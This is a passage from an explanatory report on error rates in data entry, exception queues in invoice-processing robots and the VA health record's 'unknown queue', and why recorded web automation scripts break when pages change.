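| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
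| Abstraction from medical records | 6.57% | 5.51 to 7.72% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21 to 1.60% |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.24 to 0.35% |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.08 to 0.20% |

These rates are per field. If errors in different fields are independent, about 230 of every 10,000 eight-field forms would contain at least one error after single entry, and about 110 after double entry. Double entry here means that two people enter the data independently and a third settles the differences.

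The gain from double entry was a factor of two in the pooled projects, compared with 30 in the experiments. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Barchard and Pace compared methods on the same sheets, while Garza and colleagues pooled separate projects that differed in staff, forms and software. Some of those projects also had on-screen checks that reject impossible values as a clerk types them, which removes some errors from single entry. Projects also count errors differently, and Garza and colleagues warn that this alone can change a rate by a factor of two or more. The experiments are therefore better evidence that double entry works, and the pooled rates are a better guide to how many errors real databases contain.

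The largest difference in the table is between abstraction and single entry. In abstraction, a person reads a patient's medical record, decides which information answers the question on the research form, and writes it down. The error rate is more than 20 times that of single entry, and it ranges from 70 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields across projects. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that people make far more errors when they have to interpret a source than when they only copy from it.

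### From data sheets to payments

Checking a data sheet and approving a payment both require a person to notice the rare error among entries that are usually right. The experiments give a good reason not to rely on an approver who only looks over a finished screen, since this is visual checking.

It is hard to say whether a bank approver would catch more or fewer errors than the students in the 2019 study. An approver has experience and knows that a mistake may cost millions, so he may look more carefully. But he may also go months without seeing a wrong payment, whereas the students knew they were looking for errors.

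A more important difference is that a data sheet contains the right answer for every field. The maker at Citibank was instructed to send the principal to the wash account and had to work out which fields would do this, so his task was closer to abstraction than to copying. The manual gave the right values for FRONT and FUND, but nobody on the team thought they needed it.

Ordinary double entry would not have caught the Revlon error, because the checker misunderstood the form in the same way as the maker. If he had filled it in again without seeing the maker's version, he would also have set only the PRINCIPAL field, and the two versions would have matched. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a study of four trials of drugs against intestinal worms, cites evidence that double entry is better than the alternatives even when one person does both entries. This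 makes sense if most copying errors are slips, because a person rarely makes the same slip twice. Double entry doesn't help when the person misunderstands the form, because they will make the same error both times.

Having the approver enter the intended total, rather than the fields again, could have prevented the error. Before releasing the payment, the software would have compared that total with the total of the wires it was about to send. All three people involved at Citibank knew that only the interest should go out, but they misunderstood the boxes on the menu. The approver would therefore have typed about $7.8 million, and the software would have stopped the payment because the wires totaled $901.8 million.

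Typing one total takes a few seconds, so this is also faster than full double entry, which many researchers avoid because it is slow. But the approver has to take the figure from the original instruction or the money received, not from the screen he is approving.

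## Exception queues in invoice processing and in a hospital system

When a check stops a bad case, somebody has to deal with it. An unattended robot that cannot finish an invoice puts it in an exception queue, a list of cases waiting for a person. This avoids entering the invoice wrongly, but nobody will pay the supplier until a person deals with the invoice.

### Infor's invoice robots

Infor, a business software vendor, publishes the rules its invoice robots use to sort failed invoices. Its *Exception Handling* page covers expense invoices, such as a bill for rent, and a second page covers trade invoices, which relate to a purchase order (PO). The robot gives each failed invoice a status, and staff find the invoice under one of three tabs.

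| Tab | Typical reasons |
|---|---|
| Missing Information | The robot could not extract the invoice number, date or subtotal, or the PO number on a trade invoice |
| Needs Verification | The invoice is already in the system, its type is unclear, its number is longer than 15 characters, the supplier is unknown, or a trade invoice has no PO |
| Failure | The session timed out, the document is not the right kind of invoice, or the scanned invoice already has the status "Closed" |

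Missing information is usually quick to fix, because a person can read the number off the scan and type it in. Verification takes longer. If the supplier is unknown, somebody has to find out whether it is new, whether it has changed its name or whether the invoice is fraudulent. Once a person has corrected the record, the robot processes the invoice again in its next run.

The queue contains only errors that some rule recognised, so the misread invoice number in the earlier example would not appear under any tab.

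The tabs also don't separate invoices that need a person from those that only need another attempt. Timed-out sessions and documents of the wrong kind both go under Failure, though retrying can only help with the timeouts. For trade invoices, Infor lists connection errors with the purchase-order system under Needs Verification, so a clerk may open an invoice that has nothing wrong with it.

### Business exceptions and application exceptions

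UiPath, a large RPA vendor, distinguishes application exceptions from business exceptions in Orchestrator, its program for managing robots and their queues. An application exception, which other vendors call a system exception, has a technical cause, such as a program that stops responding. A business exception means the data is incomplete or breaks a rule.

UiPath's example is a robot that copies employees' phone numbers from a database into a financial application. If the application freezes, the robot cannot find the field and raises an application exception. A retry may work because the application may have recovered. If a phone number lacks a digit, the field rejects it and the robot raises a business exception. Retrying won't fix the number, so the robot should notify a person instead. UiPath's Orchestrator therefore retries application exceptions if the firm has switched on automatic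 retries, but by default it doesn't retry business exceptions.

The script's developer decides which type of exception to raise. If the script mislabels a missing digit as an application exception, the robot retries a task that cannot succeed, and the person who could fix the number finds out later. If it mislabels a frozen screen as a business exception, staff receive a case with nothing to correct.

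Some failures are hard to label. When a search for a supplier returns an empty list, the supplier may be missing from the system, or the page may not have finished loading. One way to tell the difference is to search next for a supplier that is certainly in the system. If that search also returns nothing, the fault is technical. A changed web page is awkward too. The robot raises an application exception because it cannot find its button, but every retry fails until somebody repairs the script.

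### What the statuses mean

Orchestrator treats each invoice as a queue item and records how far it has got. UiPath lists seven statuses.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| New | The item is waiting for a robot |
| In Progress | A robot has taken the item and not yet reported a result |
| Successful | The script reported that it processed the item |
| Failed | The script reported a business or application exception |
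| Retried | The item failed with an application exception and the robot tried again |
| Abandoned | The item stayed In Progress for about 24 hours |
| Deleted | A person removed the item |

"Successful" is only as reliable as the script that sets it, so Orchestrator can record a silent failure as a success.

Abandoned items are easy to overlook. If a robot crashes halfway through an invoice, it can't mark the item as failed, so the item stays In Progress for about a day and then becomes Abandoned. A daily report of failed items would omit it under both statuses. The robot may also have crashed after clicking Save, so someone has to check the accounting system before running the item again.

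Orchestrator has a second set of statuses for reviewing failed and abandoned items. A firm can assign a reviewer, who marks the item as In Review, Verified or Retried. Marking it as Retried puts a new copy in the queue. Marking it as Verified prevents any further retry, but otherwise only changes a value in a column. A reviewer can mark an invoice as Verified without anyone having entered it, so a firm that treats that status as proof of completion may never pay the supplier.

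### Retry limits

A robot that retried without limit could spend all night on one invoice. ServiceNow, another vendor, describes the usual settings in *Using auto-retry functionality for your failed work items in RPA Hub*. The firm using the software sets a maximum number of attempts and a delay between them, and the software retries only for certain exception types.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of a random technical failure, all three attempts fail with probability $0.02^3$, or once in 125,000 invoices. But technical failures often happen together. If the accounting system is down for an hour and the robot makes its three attempts within a minute, they all fail, and so do the attempts on the invoices that follow. The robot can then move hundreds of sound invoices into the exception queue before the system comes back. A longer delay between attempts helps. So does stopping the robot after,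 say, ten application exceptions in a row, because the remaining invoices then stay in the queue as New and nobody has to review them.

### How a retry enters an invoice twice

Suppose the robot enters invoice 40817 for 1,200.00 and clicks Save. The accounting system stores the entry but freezes before it displays the new document number. The script waits 30 seconds, then raises an application exception. The cause was technical, so UiPath's rule calls for a retry. But the invoice is already in the accounts, and the retry enters it a second time. Unless another check stops the duplicate, the firm pays 2,400.00.

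The danger of retrying depends on when the failure happens and on the kind of work. If a timeout happens before the robot clicks Save, nothing has been saved and a retry is harmless. After the click, a frozen screen doesn't show whether the system stored the entry. Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Typing a phone number into an employee's record is idempotent because the second attempt overwrites the first with the same number, but adding an invoice is not, because each attempt creates a new entry. Retrying is therefore unusually safe in UiPath's phone number example.

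The search for an earlier entry, which prevents duplicates after a crash, also works here if the robot repeats it before every attempt. If the search finds an entry, the robot's own first attempt may have worked, in which case the robot only has to copy the document number and report success. But the supplier may also have sent the invoice twice, or used the same number for two different bills, and then a person should look. The robot can recognize an entry from its own earlier attempt if it writes the queue item's identifier into a notes field whenever it creates an entry. Infor's robots send every invoice already in the system to Needs Verification, which prevents duplicates, but staff then have to work out what happened each time.

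The robot's search can miss an entry that the accounting system is still saving. A delay before the retry reduces this risk. Staff can also cause duplicates. A clerk who sees an invoice stuck in the queue may type it into the accounting system to help the supplier, and the robot may enter it again later if the item stays in the queue.

Queue software can also reject duplicates before a robot starts on them. UiPath's *Field Descriptions for the Transactions .csv File* mentions a setting that requires every item in a queue to have a unique reference. If the reference combines the supplier and the invoice number, an invoice that arrives by both email and post can enter the queue only once. The setting doesn't make retries safe, because a retry is a second attempt at an invoice already in the queue.

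### How many people a queue needs

Suppose that a firm's robots process 10,000 invoices a day, that 4% of them become exceptions, and that a person needs six minutes for each one. The daily work is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 6 \text{ minutes} = 2{,}400 \text{ minutes} = 40 \text{ hours}$$

Even when a robot finishes 96% of invoices without help, handling the exceptions would take five people, each working on nothing else for eight hours a day.

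If the exception rate jumps to 20%, the firm has 2,000 exceptions and 200 hours of work a day. This is plausible, given that the invoice robot Wornow and colleagues described was right only 60% of the time at first. The five people still clear 400 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 1,600 a day and reaches 8,000 after five working days. If staff take the oldest cases first, an invoice that joins the queue then waits 20 working days before anyone opens it. Many suppliers expect payment within 30 calendar days, so some payments will be late.

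When the rate returns to 4%, the backlog stays at 8,000. The 400 new exceptions a day already take up all the team's time. The time needed to recover depends on the spare capacity. If a surge brings $S$ cases a day for $d$ days, a normal day brings $N$, and the team can clear $C$, then the backlog takes

$$T = d \cdot \frac{S - C}{C - N}$$

working days to clear.

| Staff | Cases cleared per day | Backlog after five days at 20% | Working days to clear it at 4% |
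|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 8,000 | Never |
| 6 | 480 | 7,600 | 95 |
| 7 | 560 | 7,200 | 45 |
| 10 | 800 | 6,000 | 15 |

Five people can handle the exceptions on an ordinary day, but the firm needs a sixth to recover from a bad week. Even normal variation causes trouble for a team of five. With 10,000 invoices a day and a 4% chance of an exception on each, the daily number of exceptions will often be 20 above or below 400, and the team has no spare time to catch up after the busier days.

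Staff under pressure may work faster instead. To clear 2,000 cases in 40 hours, they would have to cut the time spent on each from six minutes to 72 seconds. At that speed a clerk can do little more than glance at the invoice and approve it, which is the visual checking that did badly in Barchard and Pace's experiment. The backlog would disappear from the report, but more wrong invoices would reach the accounts.

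The six-minute figure is too pessimistic for some surges, because a sudden jump usually has a single cause, such as a large supplier moving the invoice number to another corner of the page or a website changing. If one such change causes 1,600 extra exceptions, a developer can correct the script and rerun them all, and nobody has to open them one by one. This works only if the queue records the reason for each exception in enough detail to group them. Somebody also has to notice the jump on the first day, so the firm needs an alert on the exception rate as well as on single cases.

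### The unknown queue at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The invoice example assumes that staff know the queue exists. At hospitals run by the United States Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), staff did not know about a similar queue. The VA's software was an electronic health record, not RPA, and it sent doctors' orders to the departments that carry them out. When it could not deliver an order, it put the order on a list to wait for a person, as happens with an invoice that a robot cannot enter.

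The VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, investigated the list and published its findings in *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022). The electronic health record came from Cerner, which Oracle bought in June 2022. The Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, was the first hospital to use it, starting on 24 October 2020.

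A doctor who wanted to order a follow-up appointment had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The software could deliver the order only if Cerner had linked that location to that type of order, but the list showed every location in the hospital, linked or not. If the doctor chose an unlinked location, the order appeared to go through, but the software put it in a list called the unknown queue and the department never received it.

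The queue was designed to capture orders that the software could not deliver. The VA's old record system, VistA, caught the problem earlier by warning the doctor about an invalid order and not allowing the doctor to sign it. The new system replaced this preventive control with a detective one, which worked only if somebody read the queue.

### Who knew about it

The doctors got no warning, and hospital staff couldn't open the list. A Cerner employee had to send the staff a daily report, and the staff then cancelled each order and re-entered it with a valid location. The VA's health service could not produce its own report until March 2022, 17 months after the switch.

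Patients helped reveal the problem by asking why nobody had scheduled their scans. On 28 October 2020, four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported missing orders to Cerner. The next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders, which staff had created while re-entering radiology orders from the old system by hand.

VA OIG found no evidence that Cerner had given the VA usable information about the queue before the switch, although customers had discussed problems with it on a Cerner help forum as early as 2014. The VA's Deputy Secretary at the time, Donald Remy, disputed this finding, citing minutes from January 2020 and a workshop later that year as proof that VA staff knew about the queue. According to Cerner's documents, a VA leader had also approved it, but that person and their supervisor both told investigators they had not heard of the queue before the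 switch.

Who was right matters for the contract, but Remy's own account is damaging either way. He wrote that staff did not deal with the backlog for six weeks and that Cerner did not remind them to. Even if somebody mentioned the queue in a meeting, nobody at the hospital had the job of emptying it.

### How many orders, and what harm

Between October 2020 and June 2021, the software failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 were for other services, such as follow-up appointments and referrals. Remy argued that the radiology orders should not count because they came from walk-in patients and had been filled. VA OIG kept them in the total because radiology staff had to deal with every one. The total is a fair measure of how often delivery failed, but if Remy was right about the walk-ins, it overstates how many patients went without care.

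In June 2021 the VA's health service began a clinical review of 1,286 orders, which 273 doctors and other staff had entered. The reviewers identified 149 cases of harm, of which two were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. Major harm includes any case that led to a hospital stay, moderate harm includes a need for a higher level of care, and minor harm covers patients who had no injury and needed no extra care.

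In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks for a homeless veteran who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. The order went to the unknown queue, and nobody scheduled the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called a crisis line with a plan to harm himself, and a hospital admitted him. In a moderate case, a patient with swollen legs never got an appointment for compression stockings and later needed urgent care. A patient with uncontrolled diabetes, whose case the reviewers rated minor, waited 14 months for an appointment about treatment.

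These are judgements by the VA's own clinicians, and VA OIG did not check the underlying data independently. Nobody can be sure that the psychiatric patient would have avoided hospital if he had been seen on time. Remy wrote that the events "potentially resulted in harm" and asked for a comparison with unfilled orders in the old system. A comparison would help show whether patients were worse off overall, but it would not excuse this fault, because the old system stopped doctors from signing invalid orders.

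The late discovery also made each case take longer to resolve. The first round of clinical review took more than 400 hours, and a second round by physicians took almost 56. Hospital staff then spent an estimated 597 hours on their own review and on carrying out the orders. If these figures do not overlap, that is about 49 minutes an order, compared with six minutes for the invoices above. When staff open an exception months later instead of the next morning, they have to find out what happened to the patient in the meantime as well as correct the error.

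### Repairs, and two different counts

Cerner removed the unlinked locations from the list in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. These measures reduced the problem but did not end it. When VA OIG ran a report on 16 May 2022, it found 206 orders in the queue.

On 23 June 2022, the official in charge of the new record told VA OIG that the work was complete and that the queue contained 28 orders on average. The investigators had run a report that morning and found 522. Remy's written response gave 28 as the May average for Mann-Grandstaff alone, while the 522 orders came from six medical centres, which may explain the gap. He added that Mann-Grandstaff had only five orders in the queue on the day of the meeting. Both counts may have been correct, but a manager who heard only the lower one would have thought the problem was nearly over everywhere.

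VA OIG made two recommendations. Its summary page lists one, about why Cerner had not informed the VA, as closed and "not implemented" in September 2022, and the other, about evaluating the queue and the repairs, as closed and implemented in February 2023.

The VA later paused the rollout of the new record for almost two years and resumed it in April 2026. It added 13 hospitals that year, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. In MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026), Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence said that the VA now monitors order queues more closely and had seen no critical patient safety issues since the 2026 rollouts began. His statement is weak evidence about the queue, since most of the harm that reviewers found in 2021 was minor or moderate and would probably not count as critical.

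Reports of safety problems rose after hospitals switched. The VA's secretary attributes the rise to better surveillance and says harm did not rise with it, according to FedScoop's *VA secretary*. A nurses' organisation counters that reports were still up to 1.7 times their earlier level through 24 months. These reports cover the whole record system, so they can't show whether orders still get lost. The number and age of undelivered orders at each hospital would be more useful.

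### An owner, an alert and an age limit

Remy also reported that hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest opposed abolishing the unknown queue because, now that they knew how to use it, they thought it made patients safer. Their view is reasonable because an order on a list is easier to recover than one the software has discarded. The harm came from the way the VA and Cerner ran the queue.

An exception queue needs a named person whose job includes emptying it. The VA eventually gave each new hospital one person and two deputies for this. At Mann-Grandstaff, monitoring the queue took staff an estimated 165 hours between November 2021 and early May 2022, or about six hours a week, so somebody needs working time set aside for it. Software can help by assigning the cases. Oracle's *Exceptions* describes how PeopleSoft sends unmatched items from a bank reconciliation to a particular user's worklist.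 In UiPath's software, only the assigned reviewer sees a review request on the page for such requests, which is a reason to have deputies to cover holidays.

Both the queue's owner and the person who can correct a case need an alert when it arrives. In the hospital, that person was the doctor, who knew which clinic the patient needed and could have chosen another location in seconds. For an invoice without a PO number, it is probably the employee who placed the order, since an accounts clerk could only forward the question.

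An age limit ensures that a case its owner has missed or put off reaches somebody else. Qiu's reconciliation guide used 14 days as an example, but a single limit doesn't suit every case. An order for an appointment in four weeks can wait a day or two, while an urgent scan cannot, so the limit should depend on when the work has to be done. Firms should also count a case's age from the day they received it. Each retry in Orchestrator creates a new queue item, so if a firm measures age from the newest item, a three-week-old invoice could appear to have arrived that morning.

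### A count that has to balance

An owner can only empty the list that he or she can see. To check that the list is complete, the firm has to account for every case:

$$\text{waiting at start} + \text{received} = \text{finished} + \text{removed} + \text{waiting at end}$$

Suppose 400 invoices are waiting in the morning and 10,000 more arrive. The robots finish 9,600, and staff finish 400 and remove 10 duplicates. That should leave 390 invoices waiting in the evening. If the exception queue contains only 350, the other 40 are somewhere else. They might be marked In Progress on a robot that has crashed, or be in a queue that nobody knows about. The firm should count invoices rather than queue items, because every retry adds an item.

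The number of invoices received has to come from outside the queue, for example from the mailbox where they arrive, because a count taken in the queue software will miss any invoices lost on the way. At Mann-Grandstaff, the equivalent check would have compared the orders doctors signed with the orders departments received. It would have shown a gap of 2,000 on the first day, without any patient having to ask about a scan.

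The VA has had the same problem with a billing report. Its staff review a monthly report of hospital visits coded as not billable to the patient's private insurer, so that they can correct the wrong codes. In October 2026, VA OIG published an audit that compared this report with a second VA database. According to Bureaucracy Times' *VA's Missed-Billing Safeguard Listed Less Than Half the Records* (2026), 12.6 million of the 23.5 million coded visits in 2024 had never appeared on the report. Staff told the auditors that they had no access to the second database and did not know about the missing visits. VA policy didn't require anyone to compare the two, so staff could review the whole report and still miss more than half of the visits.

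The loss is much smaller than one would expect from the number of missing records, because the auditors estimated that about 99% of the codes were right. Even so, about 985,000 of the missing visits were in categories that VA policy requires staff to review. The auditors valued these visits at about $1.9 billion, which is not an estimate of what the VA failed to collect.

A balanced count can still include cases that were finished wrongly, such as an order sent to the wrong clinic. It also can't reveal a case that should have become an exception but didn't. A robot raises an exception whenever one of its rules fails, but an agent may guess and continue, and the firm would count the case as finished.

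## Recorded web scripts that broke when pages changed

A robot that can't find a field raises an exception, but one that finds the wrong field carries on. Both problems often start when somebody changes a screen that the robot uses. Software testers have the same trouble with the scripts they write to operate screens, and researchers have counted how often those scripts break.

For *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (2016), Hammoudi replayed recorded scripts on 453 versions of eight web applications and found 1,065 breakages. The selectors that the scripts used to find buttons and fields caused 784 of them (73.6%). The work was her master's thesis at the University of Nebraska, and she also published it as a conference paper with Gregg Rothermel and Paolo Tonella.

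### Three ways to find a field

A web page is made of elements, such as text boxes, buttons and links, which sit inside one another like folders. Developers can give an element attributes, which are named values in the page's code that users normally don't see. The most useful attribute is the id, a name that only one element on the page should have.

A recording tool stores each step a person takes on the page as an action, a selector and a value. One step might be to type (the action) "John Smith" (the value) into the box whose id is "FullName" (the selector). The selector can identify an element by an attribute, its visible text or its position.

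An attribute selector still works when the element moves to another part of the page, but fails when a developer changes the attribute's value. In PHPFusion, a program for managing websites, one text box had the id "user_name" in version 7.00.06 and "AdminUsername" in version 7.00.07, so Hammoudi's test could no longer find it. Many of the breakages came from small changes like this that a user would never notice, such as "submitbutton" becoming "SubmitButton".

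A text selector looks for words on the screen, such as a link or a label, so it fails when somebody rewords them.

A position selector describes where the element is in the page. It may follow the page's nesting ("the fifth input inside the form's first block") or count similar elements ("the third text box"). This is useful when the script couldn't otherwise tell several elements apart. But if somebody adds, removes or moves an element, the selector may match nothing or match a different element.

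Some ids depend on a field's position. If an application numbers its fields automatically, the third field might have the id "field3". When a developer inserts a field above it, a different field can get that id.

### What broke in eight applications

The applications included Joomla, a popular program for publishing websites, and Dolibarr, which companies use for sales, purchases and banking. For each one, Hammoudi recorded tests on the oldest version until the tests had used every input field and clickable item at least once. She then took each later version in order, running the tests, noting the cause of each breakage, repairing the tests and adding new ones for new functions. She never looked at a version in advance, so she could not choose selectors to suit it.

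A test fails when it exposes a fault in the application, and it breaks when it no longer fits a page that may be working correctly. Hammoudi counted causes of breakage rather than broken tests, so a selector that combined an attribute, a path and an index could count three times.

| Cause | Breakages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Selector: attribute | 474 | 44.5% |
| Selector: path through the page | 131 | 12.3% |
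| Selector: index | 116 | 10.9% |
| Selector: visible text | 63 | 5.9% |
| Changed values or required inputs | 162 | 15.2% |
| Pop-up box added or removed | 53 | 5.0% |
| Change in page reloading | 38 | 3.6% |
| Change in session timeout | 28 | 2.6% |
| Total | 1,065 | 100% |

She worked out these categories from the 722 breakages in five of the applications. The 343 breakages in the other three all fitted them.

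Attribute selectors caused the most breakages, but they aren't necessarily the worst choice, because the thesis doesn't count how many selectors of each kind the tests contained. If most selectors used attributes, they could cause most of the breakages and still be the most reliable kind.

Automatically generated ids caused more trouble than the thesis's total of 56 suggests. Its counts for the eight applications add up to 86, more than for any other type of attribute.

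Each update caused 2.4 breakages on average. By the last version, each application had between 36 and 57 tests. All 48 updates to PHPFusion broke something, while 20 of the 78 updates to Address Book, a contact manager, broke nothing. So even after several harmless updates, a firm can't assume the next one will be harmless.

Later papers repeat the 73.6% figure without adding independent evidence for it. *ReproBreak* (2026), a collection of broken selectors from open-source projects, cites it as background. The 2016 study found that selectors caused this share of the breakages, but *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* (2021) reports that 74% of web tests break because a selector fails, which a reader could take to mean that three quarters of all tests break.

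### Test scripts as a stand-in for robots

Test scripts are a fair substitute for robots in this comparison because they find fields in the same way. When a developer renames a field, a test and a robot that use the old name can no longer find it. Robots also work in desktop programs, which Hammoudi did not study. *A Systematic Literature Review of Test Breakage Prevention and Repair Techniques* (2019) extended her categories to desktop and mobile programs with data from 41 studies, and found some overlap in the causes.

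Her numbers are a poorer guide to how often a robot will break. She wanted the tests to use every field in an application, while a robot may use only two or three screens, so many updates that broke one of her tests would not affect a particular robot. The developer of a robot may also choose selectors more carefully than a recording tool does. But robots handle real documents, which cause other failures, for example when an invoice has a new layout.

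Tests are also better protected against wrong matches. Many contain assertions, steps that compare the page with an expected value and stop the test if they differ. A robot has such checks only if its developer wrote them. Tests also use invented data, so an entry in the wrong box does no harm, whereas a robot changes real accounts.

Robots may also be at a disadvantage because the people who change the page often work for a different firm and may not know the robot exists. But breakages are common even when developers have tests. Joomla's first version came with a set of tests, and Hammoudi still counted 138 breakages from attributes in Joomla.

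### A new box on the invoice form

Suppose a robot enters invoices in a form with three text boxes. An update adds a box for deposits, and the developers rename the old amount box to avoid confusion.

| Position | Old form: label (id) | New form: label (id) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier (supplier) | Supplier (supplier) |
| 2 | Invoice number (invoiceNo) | Invoice number (invoiceNo) |
| 3 | Amount (amount) | Deposit paid (depositPaid) |
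| 4 | none | Total amount (totalAmount) |

That night the robot has to enter 1,200.00 for invoice 40817. If its selector is "the box with the id amount", the robot finds nothing, stops before typing the amount, and raises an exception. The same happens with every other invoice until somebody corrects the selector, so the firm has a full exception queue in the morning but no wrong entries.

A selector that looks for the exact label "Amount" also finds nothing. One that accepts any label containing "amount" finds the Total amount box, so the robot works as before, though partly by luck. If the developers had called the new box "Deposit amount", two labels would match, and a script that took the first would type the total into the deposit box.

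If the selector is "the third text box", the robot types 1,200.00 into the Deposit paid box. Reading the value back with the same selector doesn't reveal the mistake, because the robot reads the deposit box and finds the 1,200.00 it just typed.

The robot then clicks Save. If the form requires a total, an error message appears and a well-written script stops. If the form treats an empty total as zero, the accounting system saves an invoice for 0.00 with a deposit of 1,200.00 and displays a document number. The robot writes "done", and the accounts now show that the supplier owes the firm 1,200.00.

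### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure stops the robot or raises an exception, so someone can find out about it. In the example, the id selector fails loudly, but the position selector fails silently if the form accepts an empty total.

Hammoudi further distinguishes direct breakages, where the test stops at the step that caused the problem, from propagated breakages, where it continues and stops at a later step. In her example, a developer removes the full-name box from a registration form. A selector that counts elements then picks the "Female" button instead of "Male", and the test continues for a few steps until an expected warning about the missing name doesn't appear. An engineer who checks only the step where the test stopped will miss the earlier error.

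In a silent breakage, the test runs to the end without checking what it was supposed to check. Hammoudi doesn't report how many breakages were of each kind. Her total probably leaves out many silent ones, since she recorded the cases in which a test broke. *ReproBreak* may also miss silent breakages. Its method checks whether an update broke a selector by putting the old selector back into the test and running the test on the updated application. If the test passes, the selector counts as unbroken, but a test can presumably pass with a selector that matches the wrong element.

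Silent failures take much longer to fix. Suppose the robot processes 500 invoices on the night after the update. With the id selector, a developer can correct one line and rerun all 500 exceptions. With the position selector, the robot marks 500 wrong entries "done", and somebody has to work out when the errors began and correct each entry. At the six minutes an invoice used earlier for exceptions, this takes 50 hours, and some payments may already have gone wrong.

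A developer can add checks that catch many silent failures. The script can read the label beside a box before typing and stop unless the label is "Amount". In the example, it would find "Deposit paid" and stop. The script can also open the saved invoice in a separate report and compare its total with the one on the document, which would reveal the 0.00.

These checks cause some unnecessary stops. If somebody changes only the label, from "Amount" to "Total", the robot stops even though it has found the right box. Such stops are worth accepting for a box that holds money, because a person can confirm the new label in a minute. They may not be worth accepting for a robot that only copies delivery dates into a weekly summary.

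### What maintenance costs

Even a small robot can need a lot of upkeep. Wornow and colleagues describe a hospital robot that handled two narrow tasks, for one insurer and one department. It broke when the hospital made quarterly updates to its electronic health record and when insurers changed their websites, which happened constantly. The hospital spent about 18 months developing and deploying the robot, which saved roughly a fifth of one full-time post. The hospital also paid the vendor to oversee it, and its own managers still reviewed the output by hand.

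The company with the invoice robot saved far more labour, but it also decided not to extend RPA to other work. It had paid the vendor $150,000 and consultants $100,000, and three employees had spent time connecting the robot to its systems. Only about half of the other processes it wanted to automate seemed feasible. Some of the robot's upkeep came from adding new invoice formats rather than from changed screens.

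Both accounts come from interviews, and the paper proposes a language-model system as an alternative to RPA, so the two cases may be worse than average. They still show that a firm should weigh repairs and reviews against the hours a robot saves. If a robot saves only a fifth of one full-time job, a modest amount of repair and review work could use up the savings.

Vendors paid for the best-known surveys of how often robots break. Tricentis, which sells test automation software, claims in its press release *RPA Reality Check* that 45% of firms deal with broken robots at least weekly. According to QA Financial's *Software test automation key to firms success in scaling RPA*, Tricentis commissioned the research firm Forrester to survey 271 decision-makers in the United States. A higher figure, 69%, comes from Robocorp, an RPA vendor. IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users* dates that survey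 to May 2022 and says it covered mainly IT teams.

Even an impartial survey of how often firms' robots break would be hard to interpret, because the answer depends on how many robots each firm has. If each robot breaks once every two years, a firm with 100 robots will have about one breakage a week, while a firm with two will have one a year. Repair time is more useful to know. In Robocorp's survey, 41% of respondents said that fixing a broken robot took more than five hours. If the robot runs overnight and the repair takes most of a day, staff may have to do that day's work by hand.

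### Backup selectors and automatic repair

A developer can store several selectors for the same box, such as its id, its label and its position. How the robot handles disagreement between them matters more than how many there are. Suppose the script tries them in order until one matches. On the new invoice form, the id and the exact label match nothing, but the position matches the Deposit paid box. The script then uses the wrong box without reporting an error, whereas without the position selector it would have stopped with one.

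Requiring at least two selectors to find the same box is safer. On the new form, only the position selector finds anything, so the robot stops. If the developers had added the deposit box without renaming the old one, the id and label would both still have found the right box, and the robot could have continued. The rule fails when one change makes two selectors find the same wrong box, for example when ids are numbered automatically by position.

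Other software tries to repair a selector after it breaks. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* describes a method that compares the structure of the old and new pages to match their elements, then updates the selector to point to the matching element. This works well if the original element is still on the page and no other element resembles the old version more closely.

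Repair can go wrong on the invoice form. Suppose a simple repair tool compares the old Amount box with each box on the new form and gives one point for each matching feature.

| Feature of the old Amount box | Deposit paid | Total amount |
|---|---|---|
| It is a text box | 1 | 1 |
| It is third on the form | 1 | 0 |
| It follows Invoice number | 1 | 0 |
| Its label is "Amount" | 0 | 0 |
| Its id is "amount" | 0 | 0 |
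| Score | 3 | 1 |

The tool picks Deposit paid. Even if the label and the id each earned half a point for containing the word "amount", the right box would score only 2. A better tool would give more weight to names than to positions, but then it would make mistakes on pages where the names change and the layout stays the same.

*WATERFALL* (Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco, 2016) makes the comparison easier by using the intermediate versions that developers save between two releases. Suppose the developers renamed the amount box on Monday and added the deposit box on Tuesday. In Monday's version, the renamed box is still third and follows the invoice number, so the tool finds it and stores its new id. That id still works in Tuesday's version, so nothing needs repair. The owner of an office robot can rarely do this because a software vendor normally delivers only the finished release.

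Automatic repair is therefore better at suggesting a new selector than at approving one. WATER, an earlier repair tool that Hammoudi discusses, lists possible repairs for each breakage, and a person can choose among them. The robot stays idle until someone does. This is usually acceptable for a robot that enters invoices, since a few hours' delay does less harm than a night of wrong entries.

Better selectors also would not fix about a quarter of the breakages in Hammoudi's study, where 281 of 1,065 had other causes. In 54 cases the application had begun to require an input or action missing from the test, and in 73 an option had disappeared from a drop-down list. If the invoice form starts to require a cost centre, a better selector won't help. A person has to decide which cost centre each invoice belongs to and add a rule.

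Repairs take less work when scripts share their selectors. Hammoudi recommends putting all the selectors for a page in one piece of code that every script uses. If twelve robots log in to the same accounting system, a developer corrects the selectors for the login page only once. A wrong correction also affects all twelve robots, so the shared code needs more careful testing than a single script.

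### Trial runs and advance notice

A firm can avoid many breakages by running its robots on the new version of a program before staff start using it. The Federal RPA Community of Practice advises the office that runs an agency's robots to ask the owners of other systems when they plan changes, and to put the arrangement in a memorandum if necessary. Developers can then update the script and test it as they would a new one, so that it goes live with the new version of the system.

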